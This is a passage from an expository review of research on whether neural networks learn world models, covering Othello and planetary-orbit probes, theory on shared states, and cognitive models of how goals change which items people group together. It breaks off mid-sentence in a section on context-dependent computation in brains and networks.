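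Later work also found that the scores depend on training. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), Teoh, Tomar and colleagues trained an ordinary transformer on the random walks for six passes through the data, because they found that the original study's single pass was not enough. It scored 0.65 for compression and completed 85% of routes with 75% detours. Another network, which they trained to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn, scored 0.71 and completed 95%. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that training a network to predict several turns at once improved compression and detour scores on the shortest-route data.

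A network's compression score does not reliably predict how well it will handle detours. One training method that Teoh and colleagues compared produced a network that scored only 0.32 on compression but completed 87% of routes, slightly more than the ordinary transformer.

*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) gives a possible reason. Its researchers took pairs of routes that met at the same intersection and moved the destination farther away without changing the routes already taken. The compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167, although they could still decode the correct intersection from the network in 99.8% of conditions. Illegal moves became more common as compression fell. The paper attributes both changes to the network losing track of its position on rides unlike those in training. A low compression score therefore does not prove that the network's map is wrong, since a network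 with a good map could still lose track of its position.

### The inductive bias probe

A detour changes the route, but the task is still to reach the destination. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested networks on new tasks instead. They call their method an inductive bias probe, although it is a training procedure and not a small classifier. In its simplest form it works as follows:

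1. Choose the state that the network might have learned, such as the Othello board.
2. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1, and build a small dataset of inputs with the labels of their states.
3. Fine-tune the network on this dataset, meaning that its training continues on the new task.
4. Record the fine-tuned network's answers on inputs that were not in the dataset.
5. Go back to the original network and repeat with new random labels.

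Write *m*<sub>*D*</sub>(*x*) for the answer to input *x* after fine-tuning on dataset *D*. The method has two scores:

respecting state = P(*m*<sub>*D*</sub>(*x*) = *m*<sub>*D*</sub>(*x*′)), when *x* and *x*′ have the same state;

distinguishing state = 1 − P(*m*<sub>*D*</sub>(*x*) = *m*<sub>*D*</sub>(*x*′)), when *x* and *x*′ have different states.

The scores measure consistency, not accuracy. If a board's label never appears in the small dataset, either answer is acceptable, but the network should give the same answer for every sequence of moves that leads to that board.

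For example, suppose a counter moves along a line of five positions, starting at position 1. Each move is left, right or stay, and the counter can't move off either end. In four fine-tuning datasets, the labels for position 2 are 1, 0, 1, 0, and those for position 3 are 0, 1, 1, 0. Here are the answers that two imaginary networks might give after fine-tuning on these datasets.

| New input | True position | Network that tracks position | Network that tracks only which moves are legal |
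|---|---|---|---|
| right, right, left | 2 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| stay, right | 2 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| right, right | 3 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |

The first two inputs lead to the same position, and both networks always give them the same answer, so both respect state perfectly. The last two inputs lead to different positions. The first network gives them the same answer in two of the four datasets, so its score for distinguishing state is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. That is the most anyone should expect, since two random labels match half the time. The second network always gives them the same answer, because all three moves are legal at both positions, so it scores 0. Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

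### Accurate orbits, wrong forces

The main example is planetary motion. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described planets' orbits as ellipses, which is enough to predict where a planet will go next. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by gravity, and his laws also apply to problems unrelated to orbits. A network could predict orbits either way, but Newton's laws would be more useful for a new task about forces.

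Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems, written as lists of positions. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. They then fine-tuned it on 100 small datasets whose labels were simple functions of the Newtonian state (the bodies' relative positions, relative velocities and masses). The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

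Next they fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to *m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub>/*r*², where *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> are the masses of the planet and the sun and *r* is the distance between them. The network received 1% of the true forces in our solar system and predicted the rest poorly. With a larger set of solar systems, the researchers used symbolic regression, a method that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, to find out which law the network's predictions followed. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, none close to Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*<sub>1</sub>)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same method found the correct law for all five samples when applied to a simple predictor that received the true state.

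The test did not require the network to guess masses. Nobody could calculate the force on a planet from positions alone, because a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, but the network also saw two labelled points from each test system, and after that only the distance changed. The network also failed on simpler systems with two bodies of similar mass.

Vafa and colleagues tried a smaller version with three language models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3. Each model received a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, with no hint that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' predictions were poor. AI models have improved so much since then that this result is mainly of historical interest.

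### Same moves, same category

The researchers fine-tuned each network on 100 datasets of 100 examples, both for Othello and for the line of positions, which they call a lattice. They compared transformers with four other designs, all of which update a running memory one step at a time. With five positions, every network's top prediction was a legal move 100% of the time. But the transformer scored only 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it. The best network, an older type called an LSTM, scored 0.78 and 0.92. Scores were high with few positions and fell as the line grew longer.

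On Othello, more than 99% of the networks' top predictions were legal moves. Even so, the transformer scored 0.70 for respecting state, about the same as a copy not trained on Othello (0.71), and 0.62 for distinguishing state, compared with the copy's 0.84. Training on Othello made the four other designs better at respecting state but worse at distinguishing it.

To find out why, Vafa and colleagues divided pairs of different boards into those with the same legal next moves and those with different ones. The transformer's score for telling boards apart was 0.46 when the legal moves were the same and 0.63 when they differed. Every network showed the same gap, on Othello and on the lattice. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the whole board, it often got discs wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves.

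The networks were therefore partly sorting boards into categories that suited their original task. A network trained to predict the next move can reasonably group together all boards that allow the same moves, just as someone escaping a fire can group a dog with a gold watch as things to save. A new task may need different groups. If the network has learned a state that omits the differences between certain boards, no simple readout can recover them for the new task.

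A transformer is especially free to take this approach because it can look back at every earlier move at each prediction, so it doesn't have to carry forward a state that will be enough for the rest of the game. Teoh and colleagues argue that this removes the pressure to compress the past into a compact state, which may be why the transformer did worst on the lattice.

But the grouping was far from complete. A network that saw only legal moves would score 0 on boards that share them, and the transformer scored 0.46. Probes and edits also show that Othello-GPT represents individual squares. The results on some less artificial tasks suggest that this information can carry over. Vafa and colleagues relabelled the Othello games with three new questions about the board and fine-tuned networks to answer them:

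| New question | Transformer without Othello training | Transformer with Othello training |
|---|---|---|
| Does black or white have more discs? | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Does black have more discs in the top or the bottom half? | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Does black have more discs along the edge? | 96.7% | 99.6% |

Training on legal moves clearly helped the transformer answer questions that have little to do with legal moves. All three questions involve counting discs, so a network that represents each square separately has most of what it needs. Random labels for whole boards are harder to learn because the network has to recognise when two sequences lead to exactly the same board and ignore everything else it represents about the moves. The labels also have no pattern it could use. The Othello version of the probe covered only the first ten moves of a game. Its low scores are good evidence that the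 networks don't treat the whole board as the natural unit for a new task, but weaker evidence that they can't reuse the board at all.

Networks that scored better on the inductive bias probe also tended to be more accurate on the three questions. The correlations were 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96, though the comparison included only a handful of networks.

### Can a different set-up produce Newton's laws?

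In *From Kepler to Newton*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the training set-up explains the orbit result, which had seemed to suggest that transformers are bad at discovering physical laws. They made three changes to that set-up.

First, Liu and colleagues gave the network positions as ordinary continuous numbers. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, like a word. At the start of training, the symbols for neighbouring bins were no more alike than those for distant ones, so the network had to learn which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues found that a linear probe on the trained network's embeddings accounted for only 86% of the variation in each coordinate. A circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. They changed the input because a network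 without accurate positions can't calculate the accurate distances it needs to calculate gravity.

With continuous numbers, small errors built up from one prediction to the next until the planet fell into the sun or flew off to infinity, a problem Vafa and colleagues had also run into. Liu and colleagues fixed this with their second change, adding random noise to the past positions during training so that the network learned to correct for errors. With the right amount of noise, continuous numbers gave better predictions than bins at every dataset size they tried.

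These two changes made the network accurate, but its representation was closer to Kepler's description of orbits than to Newton's. When the network could see 100 past positions, linear probes accounted for about 99.8% of the variation in the ellipse's properties, such as its length and width, and about 90% of the variation in the force.

The third change limited the network's input to the current position and the one before it. In Newton's physics, two positions a short time apart are enough to calculate the next, but they are too few to fit an ellipse well. The probes now accounted for about 99.9% of the variation in the force and about 90% for the ellipse. Predictions became less accurate over long periods, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a calculation from two. Training a network only to predict orbits therefore did not favor Newton's method when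 Kepler's was available.

The high score for the force is less impressive than it looks. Over a short time step Δ*t*, a planet's acceleration is approximately

(next position − 2 × current position + previous position) / Δ*t*².

The network received two of these positions and had to output the third, so a little arithmetic on its inputs and answer would give the force. The force was also easier to calculate than in the original study, because the sun's gravitational pull was the same in every example.

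Liu and colleagues used linear probes to show that the network encodes the force. They did not repeat the inductive bias probe, so they did not show that the network could use the force for a new task with few examples. They speculate that a network with Newton's method would cope better with situations unlike its training data.

According to *From Kepler to Newton*, simple general assumptions are enough to produce a specific world model, and a network cannot learn the correct one without them. The experiments support the first claim better than the second, since a few failed set-ups don't prove that every other set-up would fail. The experiments also show that the same type of network can learn different internal descriptions of the same orbits, so the failure Vafa and colleagues found is not a fixed property of transformers. But the experimenters already knew Newton's laws when they restricted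 the network to two positions. Someone looking for an unknown law would not know which restriction to choose.

### When many tasks favour a shared state

Another way to encourage a general state is to train a network on more varied tasks. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, worked out mathematically when this should succeed. They assume a world consists of *d* hidden yes-or-no facts and that the network receives a complicated encoding of them. For the objects in the burning house, the facts might include whether each is alive and whether it is valuable.

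Their theory needs a measure of how complicated a function is. Write yes as +1 and no as −1. Any function of the facts is then a sum of products of facts, and its degree is the number of facts in the longest product. "Is it alive?" has degree 1, because the answer is just *z*<sub>1</sub>. "Is it alive or valuable?" has degree 2, because the answer is

(1 + *z*<sub>1</sub> + *z*<sub>2</sub> − *z*<sub>1</sub>*z*<sub>2</sub>) / 2.

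Zhang and colleagues assume that training finds the solution with the lowest total degree. They then compare the total degree of learning a separate function for each goal with that of learning a shared state and its readouts.

For a single task, a separate function never needs a higher total degree than a shared state, because the state may include facts that the task doesn't need. With many tasks, the state's degree counts only once. That degree is at most *d*² for *d* facts, so a shared state lowers the total once the reductions across tasks add up to more than *d*². With eight facts, for example, the limit is 64, so if the state reduces the degree of each task by four, 17 tasks are enough (17 × 4 = 68).

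That result explains why a network would learn some shared state, but not why it would learn the true facts, since a scrambled version of them contains the same information. Zhang and colleagues prove that if tasks are drawn at random from all possible functions, every such version makes the tasks equally simple to compute on average. The true facts make them simpler only if simple tasks are more common than chance would make them. In that case, as the number of tasks grows without limit, the state that makes the tasks simplest to compute consists of the true facts, possibly in a different order or with yes and no swapped.

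"Simple" here means simple in terms of the true facts. The theorem therefore relies on people tending to ask questions whose answers depend on a few real features of the world, which seems plausible for saving and selling household objects. It also requires some tasks whose answer is a single fact, though Zhang and colleagues suspect that they could often drop this condition.

The theory fits several of the experiments. Random walks and random games involve a greater variety of situations than shortest routes and championship games, and produced more coherent networks. The theory may also fit Othello-GPT, even though it learned a board from one task, because Zhang and colleagues point out that predicting the next item in a sequence can count as many tasks at once. In Othello, deciding whether each square is a legal move could count as a separate task, and all of these tasks depend on the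 same board. Because they all concern legal moves, the theory gives no reason to expect a state that suits every other purpose.

Trained networks do not meet the theorem's conditions exactly. They see a limited number of tasks, and training is not guaranteed to find the simplest solution. The theorem also assumes that each state of the world produces exactly one input. In Othello, many sequences of moves lead to the same board, so the theorem does not directly cover the ability that the compression test measures.

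The network's design matters too. Zhang and colleagues prove that with an unsuitable design, even the right mix of tasks can produce a scrambled state. In a small experiment, they replaced some of the standard operations in a transformer with simpler ones, such as squaring a number. Both versions fitted the training data almost perfectly, but the new one was better at predicting how objects would move and collide at speeds and sizes outside that data. Like the orbit experiments, this suggests that we can't tell which solution a network has found from its success on the training task.

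### What success at many goals implies

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) start with an agent that already succeeds at many goals and ask what one can infer from its behaviour. They define a world model as a set of predictions, each giving the probability *P* that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′.

They assume that the agent can see the full state of its environment, that there are finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities never change. A goal may consist of up to *n* steps in sequence, and the agent may also have a choice between sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Under these conditions, an observer who knows only how the agent acts for each goal can estimate every *P* with an error of no more than

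√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Suppose pressing a button opens a door half the time, and the agent always achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate. The error is at most about 0.24 if the agent can handle goals of 11 steps, and about 0.07 if it can handle goals of 101 steps.

The proof gives the agent either-or goals. For example, the agent's first action might commit it to getting the door to open on more than six of ten button presses, or on six or fewer. A competent agent will choose whichever is more likely. By varying the threshold and noting where the agent's choice changes, an observer can estimate how often the button works.

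Richens and colleagues also prove that long goals are necessary. If an agent's goals concern only the immediate result of its next action, observers can infer nothing about the probabilities from even perfect performance. Such an agent can choose the best action without knowing how likely that action is to work.

Competence at every goal is a very strong assumption, so they tested agents that did not meet it. In a random environment with 20 states and five actions, their agents failed completely at some goals, but the average error of the recovered model still fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. Others have since relaxed the theory's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) puts a separate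 limit on the error for each transition, since general agents are better at some tasks than others.

The theorem is consistent with the taxi results, because the networks trained on shortest routes failed almost every trip with frequent detours and so lack the broad competence the theorem requires. The theorem also doesn't settle whether a capable agent has a shared state. The proof applies to any agent, including an enormous table that lists the best action for every goal in every situation. An observer could recover the probabilities from that table, even though it has a separate entry for each goal and no internal state. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove a world model is encoded in the agent's behaviour, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

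*Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) shows how much that distinction can matter in practice. The study examined three systems, each with a component built to predict the results of actions, on simple tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. It compared the internal state each system predicted with the one it formed after the actions were taken. Some systems earned high rewards even though their predictions were inaccurate after only a few steps.

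In a system called TD-MPC2, the researchers removed the parts trained to estimate rewards and choose actions, and planned with the predictions alone. For versions that worked from camera images, performance dropped sharply on two of the three tasks, because the removed parts had been compensating for poor predictions. A version trained on 30 tasks did not show a closer link between prediction accuracy and reward either. Their correlation across those tasks was −0.11, which is indistinguishable from zero. However, the theorem involves far more than 30 goals, and the missing knowledge may have been in the parts that chose the actions, where an observer of the system's behaviour could still have found it.

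## How can one network sort the same things differently under different goals?

Which things belong together can depend on the task. Someone composing a painting might want to group a raven with a skunk because both are black, as Giallanza, Rogers and Cohen point out in *An Integrated Model of Semantics and Control, Part 2*. This is a problem for a network that groups things by similarity. If it represents a raven as closer to a robin than to a skunk, it seems bound to put the raven with the robin every time. Psychologists have worked on this problem for decades, because people's judgements of similarity also seem to shift. Their explanations have led to small networks that keep one store of knowledge and use it differently for each task.

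### Does similarity depend on the other options?

In *Studies of Similarity*, Tversky and Gati (1978) asked Israeli students which of three countries was most similar to Portugal and Spain. When the options were France, Argentina and Brazil, 45% chose France and 14% chose Brazil. When Belgium replaced Argentina, 18% chose France and 68% chose Brazil. If similarity were a fixed distance, France could not be closer than Brazil in one list and further away in the other. Giallanza and colleagues illustrate the same pattern with London, which seems most like York when the other options are Paris and Berlin, but most like Paris when they are York and Liverpool. (Tversky and Gati's own experiments on this effect used only countries.)

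Tversky and Gati's explanation is that a feature counts for more when it divides the options into natural groups. Argentina and Brazil form a South American group, which leaves France with Portugal and Spain, while grouping France with Belgium leaves Brazil with Portugal and Spain. But the average shift over twelve such pairs of lists was only 11 percentage points, and Tversky and Gati called their effects relatively small.

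Some of the shift may come from vote splitting rather than similarity. In the first list, people who think Portugal and Spain resemble South America could have split their votes between Argentina and Brazil, which together received 55% of the choices. Brazil alone received 68% in the second. The remaining rise of 13 points is about four people in a group of 29, which could easily be chance.

Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, tested this explanation in four preregistered replications. They asked people to choose the most similar option and then rank all three, because vote-splitting should not affect whether someone ranks France above Brazil. Choices shifted as in the original studies, but by less. Rankings showed no clear shift overall, although one replication, which used drawings of faces, did show one.

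Better evidence comes from experiments in which people are told what to judge. Giallanza, Campbell and colleagues, in *An Integrated Model of Semantics and Control* (2024), used 46 round objects, including fruit, vegetables and manufactured things such as balls. One group of 36 people judged which of two objects was closer in size to a third, and another 36 judged which was more similar in kind. Given a softball, someone judging size should choose an apple over a golf ball, and someone judging kind should choose the golf ball.

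The researchers used the answers to draw a map for each group, with similar objects close together. In the size group, an object's position along the main direction of the map correlated with its real size at 0.95, compared with 0.60 in the kind group. They also scored how well that position separated plants from manufactured things, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.96 in the kind group and 0.76 in the size group. So the goal changed which objects counted as similar, but people did not ignore the other property.

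### One pepper or three

People can also work out which properties matter without being told. Giallanza and colleagues describe a 2007 study by Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum on how people learn new words. Adults who saw one green pepper labeled "fep" usually applied the word to other peppers. Adults who saw three green peppers labeled "fep" applied it only to green ones. A red pepper is about as similar to three green peppers as it is to one, so similarity alone doesn't explain the difference.

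Xu and Tenenbaum explain this with probability. Suppose a quarter of all peppers are green, and before seeing any examples we think "fep" is eight times as likely to mean "pepper" as "green pepper". A green example is four times as likely if the word means "green pepper", so after one example "pepper" still leads by two to one. Three green examples are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times as likely if the word means "green pepper", so "green pepper" then leads by eight to one. With more green examples, it is harder to believe that their shared colour is a coincidence.

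This calculation needs a list of possible meanings and a starting probability for each. Giallanza and colleagues point out that the list can become enormous, since even 100 items can form about 10<sup>30</sup> different groups. Xu and Tenenbaum favoured groups that match a ready-made tree of categories. Such a tree has a category for birds but not for things that fly, so it would need an addition to explain why people group butterflies with helicopters.

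### Attention weights

The classical way to make similarity flexible is to keep the facts about each item fixed and change how much each fact counts. Roger Shepard, Robert Nosofsky and John Kruschke developed versions of this idea between the 1960s and the 1990s. Each item has a value on several dimensions, and each dimension *k* has an attention weight *w*<sub>*k*</sub> that depends on the goal. The distance between items *x* and *y* is

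*d* = Σ *w*<sub>*k*</sub> |*x*<sub>*k*</sub> − *y*<sub>*k*</sub>|,

and their similarity is exp(−*c* · *d*), where *c* determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. Identical items have a similarity of 1.

For example, let the first dimension be kind, with 0 for a bird and 1 for a mammal, and let the second be colour, with 0 for black and 1 for red. The raven is then (0, 0), the robin (0, 1), the skunk (1, 0) and the fox (1, 1). With *c* = 3, the similarities are:

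| Pair | Differ in | Kind 0.9, colour 0.1 | Kind 0.5, colour 0.5 | Kind 0.1, colour 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raven and robin | colour | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Raven and skunk | kind | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| Raven and fox | both | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Suppose one group starts with the raven and another with the fox, and the robin joins each with a probability proportional to its similarity to that animal. With most of the weight on kind, the robin joins the raven with probability 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.07), or about 92%. With the weights swapped, it joins the fox with the same probability, even though the animals' positions haven't changed. In the shared-state hypothesis, those positions are the shared state and the weights are part of the readout for each goal. Barsalou's zero weight for properties that don't matter to a goal is the extreme case.

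The formula doesn't specify where the dimensions come from or how to find the right weights for a new goal. No choice of weights could sort these four animals by size, because their coordinates contain no information about size.

### A network that needs to know the task

Giallanza, Campbell and colleagues built a network called Integrated Semantics and Control, or ISC, that learns its own dimensions and its own way of reweighting them. Its input names an item, such as "mouse", and a task, such as "what size?" or "what parts?". Its output is a set of properties, and it has to activate only those that are both true of the item and relevant to the task. For a mouse, that means "small" for the size question, and legs, eyes, whiskers and so on for the parts question. The network has three layers in between:

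- **Context-independent layer:** this receives only the item, so its representation of a mouse is the same in every task.
- **Context layer:** this receives only the task.
- **Context-dependent layer:** this combines the other two into a representation of the item that suits the task.

The context-independent layer also connects directly to the output, where it tends to activate all of the item's properties. The context-dependent layer strengthens the properties the task asks for and suppresses the rest. Giallanza and colleagues argue that a shared store makes new tasks easier to learn, but that tasks sharing it would interfere with each other if the network did them all at once. The task signal prevents this by selecting one task at a time.

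The training data came from an existing Belgian–Dutch database, for which about a thousand volunteers had listed properties of everyday things and others had checked which properties applied to which things. The version used for ISC covers 350 items in 13 categories, such as birds, tools and vegetables, with 2,896 properties. The researchers grouped the properties into 36 types and treated each type as a task. The network was therefore trained on only one type of property at a time, never on a full description of an item.

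The network still learned how the items relate to each other overall. In the context-independent layer, the items formed clusters that matched all 13 categories. The researchers also asked 30 people 234 questions about which of two words was closer in meaning to a third. Distances in this layer predicted the majority's answer 76% of the time, which was about how often an individual agreed with the majority.

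To see what the task signal does, Giallanza and colleagues measured the distances between items using only the properties each task required. Those distances had an average correlation of 0.38 with distances in the context-independent layer and 0.52 with distances in the context-dependent layer. So the task signal moved items closer together when they shared the properties the task required.

Like the people who judged round objects, the network kept some information that was irrelevant to its task. The main direction in its context-dependent layer separated living from non-living things with a score of 0.97 when the task was to name the category and 0.76 when it was to judge size. The human scores were almost the same, although the objects were different. The network kept less information about size in the category task than people did when judging kind, with a correlation of 0.2 compared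 with 0.6.

ISC's reweighting is also more flexible than the classical formula, which gives each dimension one weight for all items. In the training data, large animals tend to be dangerous, while large musical instruments tend to belong in an orchestra. During the size task, the direction from small to large in the context-dependent layer differed between animals and instruments. Giallanza and colleagues then trained a comparison network on data that included a copy of every item with the opposite size, so that size no longer correlated with any other property. They found no reliable difference between the two directions in that network.

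But ISC needs a label for the task. It learns to emphasise colour by training with an input that means "report colour". If it were given only a robin and a fox and had to find what else belonged with them, it could not infer that colour was the relevant feature.

### A network that infers the task from examples

Giallanza, Rogers and Cohen extended ISC to do this in a model called ISC-CI (CI stands for context inference). Instead of a task label, ISC-CI receives a query item and a support set of a few items that occur together. Its task is to predict whether the query item belongs with the others. The model is based on the assumption that things that occur together tend to share whatever property is relevant at the time. For example, crows, robins and ravens might appear together in the bird section of a zoo, and crows, aeroplanes and butterflies in a film about flight.

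The network works as follows:

1. It looks up each item in the support set in ISC's context-independent layer, which the researchers copied and then froze.
2. It averages the resulting representations.
3. The context layer uses the average to represent the context and to predict which property the items share.
4. The context-dependent layer combines this with the query item's representation to produce a yes or a no.

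Averaging examples can keep the feature they share and cancel the one on which they differ. In a small example, the first coordinate is +1 for a bird and −1 for a mammal, and the second is +1 for red and −1 for black. The robin is (1, 1), the raven is (1, −1) and the fox is (−1, 1). The robin and the raven average to (1, 0), which keeps "bird" and cancels colour. The robin and the fox average to (0, 1), which keeps "red" and cancels kind. The average works like a set of attention weights that come from the examples.

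For each training episode, the researchers picked one of 385 properties at random, such as "found in zoos", and then two items with that property for the support set, perhaps a zebra and an elephant. The queries were one more item with the property, such as a lion, and one without it, such as a rat. The network had to name the property and answer both queries. It trained on 500,000 episodes.

This training rewards the same inference as the peppers. Two birds could come from an episode about birds or one about animals. If the data had 30 birds among 120 animals, there would be 435 pairs of birds and 7,140 pairs of animals, so a given pair of birds would turn up about 16 times as often in bird episodes as in animal episodes. The network can learn to prefer the narrower explanation from these frequencies, without a list of possible groups or a starting probability for each.

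### How ISC-CI compares with people and other models

Psychologists often study this kind of inference by asking people to rate the strength of arguments, such as how likely ravens are to have a property that robins and crows have. Giallanza and colleagues collected 1,067 such arguments from five earlier experiments. ISC-CI's ratings matched people's about as well as those of two older models, feature overlap and similarity-coverage. Feature overlap adds up shared features using fixed weights, while similarity-coverage combines similarity with a fixed tree of categories. Since models with fixed weights did about as well, these arguments don't show that people adjust the weights they give to features.

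Another comparison did separate the models. An earlier study found that people think a property is more likely to extend from brown bears to buffalo than from brown bears and grizzly bears to buffalo. Two kinds of bear suggest that the property belongs to bears, much as three green peppers suggest that the word means green peppers. On 500 pairs of arguments with this structure, ISC-CI was the only model that showed the human pattern. Feature overlap, the similarity-coverage model and two OpenAI language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all showed the opposite. But GPT-4 showed the expected pattern on five of the six effects the researchers tested, compared with four for ISC-CI. (One of those five, a preference for varied examples, is not reliable in people.)

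In one of the researchers' new experiments, 29 people judged which was the stronger argument that bees have some property: that robins have it, or that robins and spiders both have it. Spiders are more like bees than robins are, so both older models rate the argument with spiders as stronger. But robins and bees both fly, and adding spiders, which don't, makes flight seem less relevant. The median participant chose the argument without the extra, flightless item 85% of the time, compared with 3.75% for GPT-3.5 and 1.25% for GPT-4.

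The researchers deliberately chose 80 questions on which ISC-CI disagreed with both older models, so the results exaggerate how much better ISC-CI would do on ordinary questions. It was still a real test because people could have sided with the older models. However, every question was about flying, so the results provide little evidence about other properties.

A second experiment used six properties, including being a pet, being dangerous and being something people often eat. The researchers told 50 people that an unknown category included, for example, hamsters and goldfish, and asked whether it was more likely to include parrots or swordfish. Parrots are pets, like hamsters and goldfish, whereas swordfish belong to the same ordinary category as goldfish. The median participant chose the item with the shared property 84% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-3.5. This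 is good evidence that people look for what the examples have in common, even when the examples belong to different familiar categories.

ISC-CI did less well on a different puzzle about similarity. Most people think "donkeys are like horses" sounds better than "horses are like donkeys", although a distance should be the same in both directions. Tversky had explained this with a formula that subtracts each item's distinctive features from the features they share:

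*S*(*a*, *b*) = θ*f*(*A* ∩ *B*) − α*f*(*A* − *B*) − β*f*(*B* − *A*).

Here *A* and *B* are the features of the two items, *f* measures how prominent a set of features is, and α is larger than β because people focus on the item they are describing. Horses have more distinctive features than donkeys, so the formula gives "horses are like donkeys" a lower score than "donkeys are like horses". In ISC-CI, the difference comes from how often each animal turns up in contexts that suit the other. On 34 pairs for which people had a clear preference, ISC-CI matched that preference 76% of the time, Tversky's formula 88%, GPT-4 85% and GPT-3.5 56%.

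The last test again examined how the other options affect people's choices. The researchers asked people whether mice, aeroplanes or buses were most similar to blackbirds, and replaced buses with hamsters for a second group. They expected the first group to favour mice, which are alive, and the second to favour aeroplanes, which fly. Choices shifted in the expected direction in 38 of 41 such sets. With an added mechanism for choosing among three options, ISC-CI matched people on 36 of the 38, compared with 21 for GPT-3.5 and 7 for GPT-4.

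This is ISC-CI's most impressive score, but vote-splitting could explain some of the shift in people's choices. The researchers counted choices rather than asking for rankings, so hamsters could take votes from mice without changing anyone's opinion of how similar a mouse is to a blackbird. *Diagnosticity* also offers another formal model of the effect, though Giallanza and colleagues knew of none besides their own. That model is based on quantum probability theory and predicts that the effect can disappear or reverse for some sets of options.

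GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. In *Context-Sensitive Semantic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Giallanza and Campbell (2024) found that leading models' answers changed with the context and the task, but embeddings from text-embedding models changed less.

### What the researchers built in

ISC and ISC-CI show that one network can re-sort the same items using a single store of knowledge and a learned signal that controls how the network uses it. ISC must use its store, because information about an item can reach the output only through the context-independent layer. ISC-CI also provides some evidence that a representation can carry over to a new task. ISC learned its store by listing properties, and ISC-CI used the same store, unchanged, to decide which items belong together, although it needed half a million training episodes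 to learn how.

But the researchers built the shared store into ISC. Its context-independent layer receives no information about the task, so it has to represent a mouse the same way for all 36 tasks. The experiments therefore don't show that an ordinary network would develop a shared store by itself. Each item also has its own input unit, so neither network has to recognise a mouse from a picture or a description, and neither can handle an item that was not in its training data.

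People had also made many of the decisions about what matters. The training data recorded that zebras live in zoos and that lions are dangerous, so the networks did not have to discover those facts. Although ISC-CI needs no task label when it answers a question, it received the correct shared property in every training episode. The new experiments with people used properties from the same database, such as flying and being a pet. A stricter test would use a goal that matches none of the training properties, such as choosing what to save from a fire. A dog and a photo album belong together under that goal, but for different reasons.

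The special design may not be essential, however. In a pilot study, Giallanza and colleagues trained a transformer, a more general network, on the same objective as ISC-CI. The transformer eventually reached the same error, but needed ten times as many episodes. This result doesn't show whether it uses a shared store.

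## What happens inside a network when the sorting rule changes and the inputs do not?

ISC can re-sort items because its designers gave it one layer for the item, another for the task and a third to combine them. Brains and language models don't have labelled parts like these, so researchers have to use recorded activity to work out how these systems handle a rule change. In the standard experiment, the stimuli stay the same while the correct responses change.

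### Two questions about the same stimulus

In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (2013), Mante, Sussillo and colleagues showed monkeys patches of moving coloured dots. On some trials the monkeys had to report the main colour, and on others the main direction of movement, so the same patch could require different responses.

According to Neuroscience News, the researchers were surprised to find that signals about both features reached the same circuit in the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. A brain could make this task easy by blocking the irrelevant feature before it reaches the areas that make decisions. Mante and colleagues also trained a recurrent network, which updates a running state as each input arrives, to do the same task, and it too could select the relevant feature within a single circuit.

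How the monkeys' circuit makes the selection is less clear. In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) found that two models fitted the recordings equally well. In one, the rule changes how the circuit processes its inputs, while in the other it slightly changes the inputs themselves.

### A mixture of everything, or one axis per rule

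In *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022) gave people and networks similar problems. They asked 32 people to decide which trees to plant in each of two gardens. In one garden, a tree's success depended on how leafy it was, and in the other, on how many branches it had. The people knew which garden each tree was for but had to discover which feature mattered there. Their accuracy rose from 64% to 88% with training.

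The networks did a simpler version of the task. They received an image of a blurry blob and had to judge its horizontal position under one rule and its vertical position under the other. An extra input indicated which rule applied. Each network had a single hidden layer between its input and its output. The researchers varied the size of the initial random weights.

With large starting weights, the hidden layer remained a random mixture of both positions and the rule, and learning mostly changed the weights between that layer and the output. Researchers call this the lazy solution. With small starting weights, the network reached what they call the rich solution, in which the hidden layer itself changed. Under each rule, it kept the relevant feature and largely suppressed the irrelevant one, and it put the two relevant features on perpendicular axes.

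A network with two hidden units can show how the rich solution works. Let *x* and *y* be the blob's horizontal and vertical positions, each between −1 and 1, and let *c* be 1 under the horizontal rule and −1 under the vertical rule. The units compute

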